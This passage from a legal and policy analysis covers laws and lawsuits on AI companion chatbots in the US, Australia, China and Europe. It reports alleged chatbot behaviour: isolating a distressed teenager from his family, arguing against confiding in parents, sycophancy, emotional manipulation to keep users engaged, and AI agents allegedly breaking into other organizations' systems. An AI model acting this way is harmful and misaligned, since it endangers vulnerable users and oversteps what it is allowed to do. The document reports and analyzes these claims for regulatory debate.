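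### Limits on access and content

Under Australia's code, a provider first assesses how likely its system is to generate restricted material, such as pornography, content about self-harm or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, the provider must check ages, control access and monitor how well these measures work. If the risk is medium, it must either check ages or build, test and update safeguards against the material. A company can therefore avoid asking every adult for proof of age by making its product safer.

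The code also applies to platforms that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. They must require customers to comply with Australian law, handle complaints, and report to the regulator. Anyone can turn an openly available model into a companion, and a small company abroad may ignore the Australian regulator but might listen to the platform that supplies its model. The code can do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

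Colorado's law, which the governor signed on May 29, 2026, covers conversational AI in general, not only companion chatbots. According to Eichen and Leong, it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Its other main provisions protect minors. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* lists data privacy, protection against sexually explicit content, suicide prevention, reducing harm to mental health, and account tools for parents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Fox and Shah's *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts* (2026).

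Healthier Colorado's *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026) called Colorado's conversational AI law the strongest of its kind in the country. Five months later, the head of Common Sense Media said much the same of New York's. Neither claim was based on results from the laws. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026), an official cost estimate, projected only minimal extra work for the state, so Colorado doesn't seem to have planned for much enforcement.

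The two 2025 American laws focus on suicide. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol that takes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including by referring the user to a crisis service. California requires companies to have a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. Companies must publish the details on their websites.

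Neither law sets an acceptable error rate. A company whose classifier missed half the people in danger could still argue that its efforts were reasonable, and few outsiders would have the data to show otherwise.

California may also have weakened its protection of children for the first half of 2027. When a company knew that a user was a minor, SB 243 required it to disclose that the chatbot was AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. Adam's Law deletes these duties. The text that GovBuddy reproduces does not delay the deletion, so it should take effect with the rest of the law on January 1. Most of the duties that replace them do not start until July 1.

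For six months, California's companion chatbot statutes would contain no rule against sexual conversation with a user the company knows is 14. This gap is probably a drafting mistake, and the legislature could have avoided it by delaying the deletion too. The crisis protocol stays in force, other laws still protect children from sexual material, and companies have little reason to remove safeguards they will need again in July.

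### Reminders and banned behavior

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companions to tell users, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours. Character.AI's users typically spent about two hours a day on the app, so most would see only the opening notice. California requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and few users think so. The evidence that such reminders reduce attachment is weak.

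Adam's Law goes much further into what a chatbot may say to a child. From July 2027, a company that admits children must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behavior. Some concern dangerous content, such as encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating. Others closely match the tactics and habits that researchers have measured in companion apps. The chatbot should not:

- discourage breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often
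- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- ask for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going
- express romantic interest or claim a special understanding of the child
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praise the child out of proportion to the context
- encourage the child to hide their use of it or get around parental controls

It also may not try to diagnose or treat a child's health problems unless federal regulators have approved it as a medical device for that purpose. It can still give a child information about abuse, neglect or bullying.

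The phrase "reasonable measures" matters because no company can guarantee what a language model will write. A company hasn't necessarily broken the law if its chatbot occasionally tells a child that it missed them. The company has a better defense if it trained the model against such replies, tested it and fixed the failures it found.

New York's S9051B has no such allowance. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes it unlawful to provide a minor with design features that, "at any point" in an interaction, do any of the following:

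- suggest that the chatbot is a human or a character who is human, alive or has human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present output as its own opinions or emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- raise the user's emotions without being prompted
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
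- deceive minors about its being a machine without feelings
- simulate companionship, or deceive minors, in other ways that the attorney general identifies in regulations
- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or excessive drug or alcohol use
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults
- put engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
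- produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

A provider may offer these features only to users it has established are adults, using an approved method. A provider that never checks ages may not offer them to anyone, so it can't defend itself by saying it didn't know a user was a minor.

Several of the bans apply to ordinary conversation. If a 16-year-old asks which of two essay openings works better, a chatbot that answers "I prefer the second" has arguably given a personal opinion. A chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln in a history lesson is suggesting that it is a human character. The law doesn't define flattery, so even "good question" is a risk. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data and AI policy, who makes this criticism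 and asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

The ban on raising emotions could also interfere with safety. If a boy mentions that he has given away his guitar and won't need it any more, a good adult would ask how he is feeling. A cautious company might train its chatbot not to ask. The attorney general can write rules to carry out the law, and a rule that explicitly lets chatbots ask about possible danger would help.

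### Memory and the risk of forgetting

The same stored fact can help a chatbot manipulate a child or recognize that the child is in danger, and the two states treat this problem differently.

The 12-hour limit in New York's S9051B covers information about a minor's mental health, and the text makes no exception for safety. If a girl mentions on Monday that she has been saving up pills, and on Wednesday asks how many her grandmother takes, a chatbot that remembers Monday's conversation might recognize the danger. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry signs of suicide risk from one conversation to the next, are meant for such cases. Read literally, S9051B would prevent OpenAI from using the summaries for minors in New York, who are among the people they could help most.

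California's Adam's Law turns a chatbot's memory and push notifications off by default for children until a parent changes the setting. Its definition of memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". For 16- and 17-year-olds, a provider may leave memory on if it has effective controls against the gradual weakening of its safeguards, such as limits on long conversations or on recalling risky topics. These teenagers can also reopen an old chat if the company doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. The California approach is better because it limits the use of memory to deepen attachment without making a chatbot forget a warning.

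### China's rules on dependence

Most of the American rules protect children, or people of any age who mention suicide. They offer little to an adult who is growing dependent on a companion, beyond a notice that it isn't human. China regulates dependence itself. Its national measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on July 15, 2026, also cover minors, crisis intervention, leaving a service and the use of personal data. American states spread these matters across chatbot, privacy and consumer laws, or leave them to the company.

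A rule about dependence can cover harm that no single message reveals, such as a user gradually dropping his friends. It also gives companies a reason to analyze private conversations over weeks or months to detect such patterns. False alarms are likely because heavy use alone is a poor sign of harm. In China, the agency that leads regulation of these services also oversees political censorship, so users also have political reasons to fear monitoring.

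A provider might also respond to strict rules by withdrawing its companion features. That would not be evidence that users had become less dependent, and people who lost a companion overnight might grieve as Replika's users did. A regulator would need to follow those people, as well as count the services that complied, to know whether its rules worked.

### Risk assessments, audits and penalties

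Adam's Law requires a company to assess the risks of a new or substantially changed chatbot before releasing it to children. The assessment must cover physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and illegal discrimination. The company must describe its tests, cite the public benchmarks it consulted, and name any outside experts who helped design new benchmarks. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must explain why. These rules make it harder for a company to pick only the benchmark its chatbot passes. The company must then reduce the risks it found and publish a description of its safeguards.

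A company whose chatbot is already on the market has until January 1, 2029, to complete its first independent audit, and must repeat the audit every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. Auditors can't have a financial interest in the company, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury.

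Until 2032, the audit rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI, Google and Meta earn far more than that. Most dedicated companion apps, the products built most deliberately around attachment, probably earn far less, so they may be the last to be audited. Character.AI, whose platform sold for just over $32 million, would almost certainly have been exempt.

Outsiders will also learn little from the audit results. The company sends the attorney general a summary and puts a "high-level" one on its website. The attorney general can demand the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters (2026) summarizes, required auditors to submit their reports to the attorney general. Several also required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits. Legislators dropped both requirements, along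 with punitive damages and a general duty not to expose children to unreasonable risk.

In California, a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently left notifications on for 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. New York allows up to $25,000 per violation, but it isn't clear whether each flattering message would count as a separate violation. New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and losing a model could harm an AI company more than a fine.

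The states differ most over whether victims can sue. Adam's Law allows a child who has suffered actual harm to sue over the crisis protocol, default settings, disclosures or banned behavior, but not over a missing audit or the sale of their data. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. S9051B does not let users sue. Of the two 2025 laws, only California's lets victims sue, although Fraser and colleagues write that both do. National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions* explains that the 2025 New York law has no private right of action and that the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

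When one office enforces the law, a family doesn't have to pay for a lawyer or relive a death in court. But an attorney general with many other priorities may never bring a case. New York will have a website for complaints about S9051B, and the complaints the state chooses to pursue will largely determine how the 12 bans work in practice.

Fraser and colleagues prefer Australia's system of accountability. Providers there must accept complaints, report to the regulator every year, answer its questions promptly and employ staff responsible for safety. Penalties can reach almost 50 million Australian dollars. Industry drafts the code, and the regulator approves and enforces it. This brings in technical knowledge but also lets companies help write their own rules. One of the paper's authors discloses an honorary advisory role with the regulator, yet the paper also warns that risk assessments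 can turn into box-ticking.

### Older and broader laws in Europe

The EU's AI Act has no category for companion chatbots. It requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It separately bans exploiting weaknesses that come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fraser and colleagues, however, describe companions as having been subject only to basic transparency duties such as the disclosure rule.

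Those thresholds are high. A companion that role-plays grabbing a user's arm to keep them chatting at bedtime distorts behavior, but a lost minute is hardly significant harm. One that talks a user out of seeing a doctor comes closer, though a regulator might still have to show that the company's technique was purposefully manipulative and not something the model learned from novels in its training data. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a "social situation" under the act.

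In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In 2025, it fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing the data and had no working age check, although the company said that it excluded minors. The case shows that a regulator can stop a companion service without a law on companions, but the authority had to base its case on the handling of data. If Luka had followed the data rules and verified its users' ages, data protection law would have offered much less protection against a companion that made adults dependent on it.

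Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 may not cover private conversations with a company's own chatbot, because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and for services on which people see one another's posts. It more clearly covers a character that one user creates and shares with others. In February 2026, the government said it would close this gap by applying the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The change would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, but it would do little about one that tells a lonely man he needs nobody else, because saying so isn't a crime.

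### Proposals in Congress

The Congressional Research Service describes federal bills that would require labels, links to crisis services and age verification, bar minors from AI companions, encourage breaks, and restrict how companies use personal data in replies. A national ban for minors would be stricter than Adam's Law, which lets children use companions under certain conditions. The ban's effect would depend heavily on how it defined an AI companion. Under a definition like the CHAT Act's, a 15-year-old barred from Replika could have the same conversation with ChatGPT.

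As of August 2026, the Congressional Research Service described these bills as introduced, and Levy reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI. Any bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could fund long-term studies of how companions affect users and public health. That idea has attracted less attention than a ban, but it would provide evidence of long-term effects, which nearly every other proposal lacks.

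A single set of federal rules would spare companies from building separate versions of their chatbots for New York, Colorado and California. But if those rules overrode stronger state laws, children in those states could lose protections. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, so whether a federal law overrides state laws is likely to matter as much as the duties it places on companies.

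### Public health or parents' choice

Supporters of strict rules would regulate companion chatbots somewhat like polluting factories. Fraser and colleagues argue that a company keeps the profit from long conversations, while families and public services bear much of the burden when a user gets worse. In their view, no single customer can correct this by choosing well, so the state should set limits that apply to everyone.

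Gambling is a closer comparison than pollution, because the person harmed by a companion chatbot is usually also its customer and may be getting something they value. Most gamblers come to little harm, but a few are ruined, and the industry has an incentive to keep the heaviest users playing. Governments therefore regulate gambling products as well as warning gamblers.

Rules that apply to everyone can also prevent more harm than stronger protections that few families use. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 10 million teenagers use chatbots and one in 1,000 comes to serious harm each year, 10,000 are harmed. A default setting that prevented a fifth of that harm would protect 2,000 of them. A parental control might prevent three-fifths of it, but if only one family in 10 switched it on, it would protect 600, and fewer if those were mostly the families whose children were already safest.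 Low take-up is likely because parents have limited knowledge of what their teenagers do with chatbots.

The default also restricts 9.99 million teenagers who would have been fine without it. California's governor made a version of this argument in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, an earlier bill on children's chatbots. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* quotes his veto message, in which he called the conversations that the bill targeted "abhorrent" but objected to a law that could effectively ban minors from using the technology. He promised to work on another bill the following year, and signed Adam's Law 11 months later.

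Business groups raised the same objection to S9051B. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*, the Business Council of New York State said the bill would in effect keep minors away from increasingly essential tools. The objection is more convincing for a general-purpose chatbot than for a romantic companion. A company that can't stop its model from occasionally offering an opinion may find it safer to exclude teenagers than to risk $25,000 each time. Teenagers would then also lose the chatbot's help with subjects such as chemistry.

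People also disagree about cost. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*, which analyzes a companion to Adam's Law, records a startup group's complaint that the bill would burden small companies disproportionately. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego objected that the bill was too weak. Delaying audits for smaller companies reduces their burden but weakens protection for children, who can become just as attached to a small company's chatbot.

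Under narrower rules, the state would require honest labels, working controls and help in a crisis, but leave most decisions to families. This approach depends on attentive parents, whereas Adam's Law sets strict defaults that families must make an effort to loosen if they want more access.

The public health case for regulation is weaker for adults, since trials so far have found little or no average effect on loneliness. It supports rules against chatbots manipulating users who try to end a conversation more strongly than it supports limits on how long people may talk.

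### Compliance and effect

A company can comply with a law on companion chatbots without helping users. For example, it can show the notice New York requires every three hours without making anyone less attached to its chatbot. Violations of a law that would have helped users can also go unnoticed.

California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their crisis protocols, including how many times they referred users to crisis services. If a company's referrals rise from 50,000 one year to 100,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, or its classifier may have improved or may be raising twice as many false alarms. The count would be more informative if companies also reported an estimate of missed cases and how many people contacted those services. Fraser and colleagues also propose that coroners record whether someone who died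 by suicide had been talking to a chatbot, which would begin to connect the reports to deaths.

Outside tests give a better idea of compliance. Months after California's referral duty took effect, the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT for Teens on prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource, and only 23% of replies named a hotline. This doesn't prove a violation, because the duty applies when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and some of the prompts may not have done so. But a prosecutor could run a similar test with prompts that clearly meet the legal standard and publish the results.

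S9051B can't have any results yet. As of October 30, 2026, two days after the governor signed it, Bot Mutiny had found no enforcement, regulation or court ruling under it. A news report said the law would start in June 2027, but the bill's text gives January 1, as does Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. Courts may narrow or block some of these rules before anyone can measure their effects.

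The different starting dates give researchers an unusual opportunity to study the bans' effects. New York's bans apply from January 2027 and most of California's from July. Researchers could survey teenagers in both states now and again in June, asking about sleep, time with friends and reliance on chatbots, and see whether the trends diverge. The comparison would fail if companies gave teenagers everywhere the New York version, because no unaffected group would be left.

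## Lawsuits, liability and proposed duties of care

New chatbot statutes mostly govern companies' future conduct, so families whose relatives have already died have to rely on much older law, which judges developed for cases such as faulty machinery, careless doctors and false advertising. A lawsuit can win these families compensation and force a company to hand over test results and internal messages that parents and researchers could not otherwise see.

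### What a plaintiff has to prove

Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died by suicide at 16, brought seven claims against OpenAI in their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. These were two versions each of defective design and failure to warn, plus unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action, which lets relatives pursue claims the dead person could have brought. Many other families have made similar claims. The usual requirements for these claims are below, though they vary from state to state.

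| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product, its design was unsafe, and the design caused the harm |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or should have known of a hidden risk, didn't warn of it adequately, and a warning would have prevented the harm |
| Negligence | The company owed the person a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable company would be, and so caused the harm |
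| Wrongful death | A wrong such as those above caused a death, and close relatives suffered a loss |
| Deceptive practices | The company made claims likely to mislead consumers; private plaintiffs usually also have to show that they lost something as a result |

Under strict liability, a family can win a design claim without proving carelessness. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). California courts also use another test, under which the company must show that its design's benefits outweighed its risks. That test may suit chatbots better, since few customers have clear expectations of how a chatbot should behave after 300 messages.

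Strict liability covers products but generally not services, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that favoring emotional intimacy over safety is a design defect, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Older cases about books partly support OpenAI. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guidebook to wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. If OpenAI wins this point, families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless.

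Failure-to-warn claims are also difficult because they depend on whether a warning would have made a difference. Another label saying that a chatbot isn't human probably wouldn't have, but a warning to parents that safeguards can weaken in long conversations might have. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that weakness four months after Adam Raine died.

### When the user was already in distress

Companies often respond that the person was already in danger before using the app, which doesn't by itself defeat a claim. The plaintiff has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the company's fault, but that fault needn't be the only cause. Someone who injures an unusually fragile person is generally liable for the whole injury.

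Suppose 300 of 10,000 people in a certain state of distress would come to serious harm in a year without a chatbot, and 400 would with a badly designed one that keeps agreeing with them. The design has harmed 100 people, but each of the 400 families can show only a 25% chance that its relative was one of them, and civil courts require more than 50%. On statistics alone, every family would lose unless the design more than doubled the risk.

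Lawyers depend on evidence about the individual, and chat logs provide a lot of it. A log in which a teenager mentions confiding in a parent and the chatbot argues against it is much stronger evidence than one full of flattery. But even a complete log leaves out what was happening at school or at home.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, for which others are liable only in limited circumstances. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counseled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a professional. A companion chatbot's provider might argue that it has no such duty either. Families suing over a suicide can answer that they allege the chatbot made things worse, not just that it failed to refer the person for help.

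Some recent lawsuits involve people with no known history of illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of the plaintiffs, says this was true of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026 after months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. If that's right, OpenAI can't point to prior illness, the most obvious alternative explanation for his death. But teenagers often hide distress, and the clinical evidence on what chatbots cause is still thin. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT induced psychosis from which they are now recovering. Unlike the family of someone who has died, they can tell a jury firsthand how the messages affected them.

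### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long romantic involvement with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app was defective and lacked adequate protections for minors. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they could support a legal claim.

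In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not where they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction will be hard to apply at trial in other cases. When a companion tells a child that it loves them, the message expresses something, but it may also result from a persona and a training method that the company chose.

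The judge wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage of the case, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. She did not decide that chatbot output can never be protected, that the app was defective, or that it caused Sewell's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the ruling too broadly when it says she rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the output.

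Nobody will decide those questions in *Garcia*, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle it and similar cases. A settlement sets no precedent, as the technology site AI Productivity points out. Other judges can follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to. Since Character.AI went bankrupt in October, anyone with a new claim against it may have to compete with its other creditors for whatever money is left. Liability is also a weak deterrent for a small companion app company that could never pay a large judgment.

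### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The Raines sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family when he told it about his distress. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but didn't end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. Their lawyer says OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market to get ahead of competitors.

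OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes a November 2025 filing in which the company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT about serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, that began several years before he used it.

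The 100 referrals could help either side before a jury. They suggest that a safeguard was working, and that Adam had many prompts to turn to someone else. They also suggest that the software repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued, which would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. What the chatbot wrote between the referrals probably matters more than their number.

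On January 30, 2026, a judge coordinated the case with about a dozen others so they could share evidence-gathering and legal rulings (Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 in all). Most of the early cases centered on adults, and only two of the eight described in the lawyers' request involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still unresolved. Coordination doesn't merge the cases, so each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative.

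Federal courts may reach different answers. In the wrongful death suit *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause the case in favor of the state proceedings. Daily Journal (2026) reports that he had "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve every issue in the federal case. He didn't rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

### Governments as plaintiffs

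Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) calls the suit a likely model for other plaintiffs. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel.

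The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to make users dependent, though such behavior doesn't by itself show what a company intended.

These claims avoid much of the problem of proving individual causation. Under most consumer-protection laws, a state has to show that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, not that they harmed any particular person. If OpenAI advertised a safeguard that often failed, that could be deceptive even if no child who relied on it was harmed. The state can prove its case from the company's advertisements and test results, without asking a jury to determine a teenager's state of mind. In the earlier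 example, each of the 400 families would lose its own case, but a state could win if the company had known about the extra risk and called its product safe.

The states still have to prove that specific statements were false or misleading. A claim that a chatbot is "trustworthy and reliable" may be too vague to test, and courts often excuse vague praise as ordinary sales talk. A company could also respond to such suits by promising less without improving its product. Penalties usually go to the state, so a grieving family might get nothing.

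The states' other main claim, public nuisance, brings back some of the causation problem because they must show that OpenAI endangered public health. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that in November 2026 a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' nuisance and negligence claims against social media companies. States have broader powers than school districts, so they may do better.

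The states want civil penalties, damages, deletion of data and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves. That request has little to do with companionship and draws on separate allegations that OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into other organizations' systems.

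OpenAI replied to the eight states' lawsuit that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack, and that it wants policies covering the whole industry. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the company also said teens spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could still include a small number of teenagers who use it for hours a day, and it doesn't address the charge of deception.

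No court has ruled on whether the states' allegations are true. The states' best reason for optimism is the $18 billion settlement over children's safety that Meta agreed to with nearly every state in August 2026. A federal judge had earlier refused to dismiss most of the states' case against Meta. The settlement shows how much pressure states can apply, but because it ended the trial, it does not show that their legal theory was right.

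British Columbia is suing OpenAI for negligence over harm to people who never used its chatbot. In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter's account over concerning conversations, but the shooter opened another. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province sued in a federal court in San Francisco on September 21. The province would spend any money it won on the community, including a new school. OpenAI expressed sympathy and said it remained committed to working with law enforcement. It has asked the court to dismiss dozens of related claims by victims and families so that courts in British Columbia can hear them instead.

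The province's case depends on what OpenAI knew. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defense would be harder to use in the province's case if OpenAI's staff had asked to call the police. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a therapist may have to protect someone a patient seriously threatens, but a therapist knows the patient and sees only a few dozen people, while a chatbot company may have hundreds of millions of users. If courts extended that duty to chatbot companies, the companies would probably report more users, including many who didn't intend to hurt anyone.

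### Free speech

The First Amendment can bar damages as well as censorship, because the threat of damages can silence people. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court rejected a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's music for their son's suicide. Chatbot companies can argue that chatbot output deserves the same protection, either as the companies' own expression or because users have a right to receive it.

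The argument from users' rights is better than the argument from the company's self-expression, since nobody at the company wrote or read the reply that a particular user received. A person who asks a chatbot about religion or politics has a real interest in the answer, and a government that could freely punish answers it disliked would have great power over what people learn. One argument against protection is that a companion, unlike a song, adjusts what it says to one person's weaknesses. Protection for speech also has limits. In 2019 Massachusetts' highest court upheld the conviction of a young woman who pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, even though her part in his death consisted of words.

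Rules on design raise a different problem, which is that they may restrict protected expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression, but it left open whether that covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In 2025 a federal appeals court mostly refused to block California's limits on personalized feeds for minors, though it did block a rule on displaying like counts. If courts treated chatbots similarly, a rule that turned off notifications at night would be fairly safe, because it applies whatever the messages say. New York's bans on flattery and on chatbots giving opinions to minors look much more vulnerable, because a regulator would have to read the messages to enforce them.

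Governments can usually require businesses to disclose plain facts about what they sell, such as "You are talking to an AI." A warning that companions damage teenagers' mental health would be easier to challenge, because researchers still disagree about how much harm companions do. In November 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Colorado law that required social media platforms to warn young users about effects on their health. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't make online services assess whether their content might harm children. The risk assessments that California's Adam's Law requires could face the same objection.

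These are only analogies, because social media platforms mostly carry what people have written. Judges may decide that text a model produces on demand deserves more, less or a different kind of protection.

### Section 230

Under Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, an online service isn't the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so people can rarely sue a social network over a stranger's post. Section 230 can also block deception claims. In September 2026 a federal judge dismissed, for now, a claim that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite the scam apps in it (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*).

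Section 230 doesn't protect a company for content it helped to create, even in part, so on the most natural reading it doesn't cover the replies ChatGPT writes. Character.AI didn't rely on it in its motion to dismiss *Garcia*. The question is harder when a chatbot repeats a web page almost word for word, or when a user writes a Character.AI character's persona and the company's model supplies its lines. In the second case, a court could protect the company from liability for the persona but hold it responsible for the lines. Some claims, such as a complaint that an app never checked users' ages, don't depend on anyone's words.

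A company that uses both defenses also risks contradicting itself. To get First Amendment protection for its own speech, it would emphasize how carefully it shaped the model's character, perhaps by citing a document like OpenAI's Model Spec. But it would have to show that the words came from someone else to use Section 230.

### When no single message does harm

Existing legal claims are poorly suited to harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a widow pays by the hour for a companion app, and over a year her use grows from 20 minutes a day to four hours. The companion is never cruel, never claims to be human and never discourages her from seeing anyone. She stops going to choir and rarely calls her sister. The company's tests show that a recent update increases use most among people who live alone, and that many of them later say they regret the time they spent. The company keeps the update because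 revenue has risen.

She would probably lose under current law. No message was dangerous, the company told her nothing false, and courts seldom award damages for a lost social life without a physical injury or a diagnosed illness.

Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care, under which providers would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and act in their users' best interests. The duty would be open-ended, so a company couldn't meet it just by completing a checklist. It would cover the widow's case because the company's own tests made the harm foreseeable and withdrawing the update would have been a reasonable step. But if she had to sue for damages, she would still need to prove that the app, rather than grief, had kept her at home. A regulator able to act on the test results alone could enforce the duty more easily.

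Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, a law professor, wants judges to create a duty of care by applying product liability to AI software. That would help people with recognized injuries, but the widow would have to find a defect in a companion that did what its maker intended.

Under a duty of loyalty, a court looks at what the company gained. Trustees and lawyers owe such a duty, and when they profit by abusing their position, a court can make them give up the money even if the client can't prove a loss. Fraser and colleagues note that Frei and Sparzynski have argued for something similar for companion providers, because users in such a vulnerable position can legitimately expect it. This duty fits the widow's case best. The court would ask what the company did with its knowledge that lonely customers were becoming dependent, and most of the evidence would be in the company's records.

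A broad duty would be hard to apply because every business profits when customers come back. Legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a related objection to an earlier proposal for social media companies, arguing that the companies' directors already owe loyalty to shareholders who want more engagement. A narrower, more easily applied rule could forbid a provider from using signs of dependence to set prices, time its messages or decide which replies to reward in training. A company that aimed an update at people living alone would break that rule, but one that merely noticed the update's effect on them and kept the money might not, so the rule would also need to cover effects the provider knows about.

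Clare Huntington, a family law scholar, starts from users' experience of companions as relationships. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarizes her argument that family law already deals with imbalances of power, abuse, neglect and the protection of minors, and uses licensing and other controls on who may enter certain relationships. Family law also addresses patterns of behavior. California courts, for example, can issue protective orders against coercive control, a pattern of behavior that unreasonably interferes with someone's freedom, without finding that any single act was violent.

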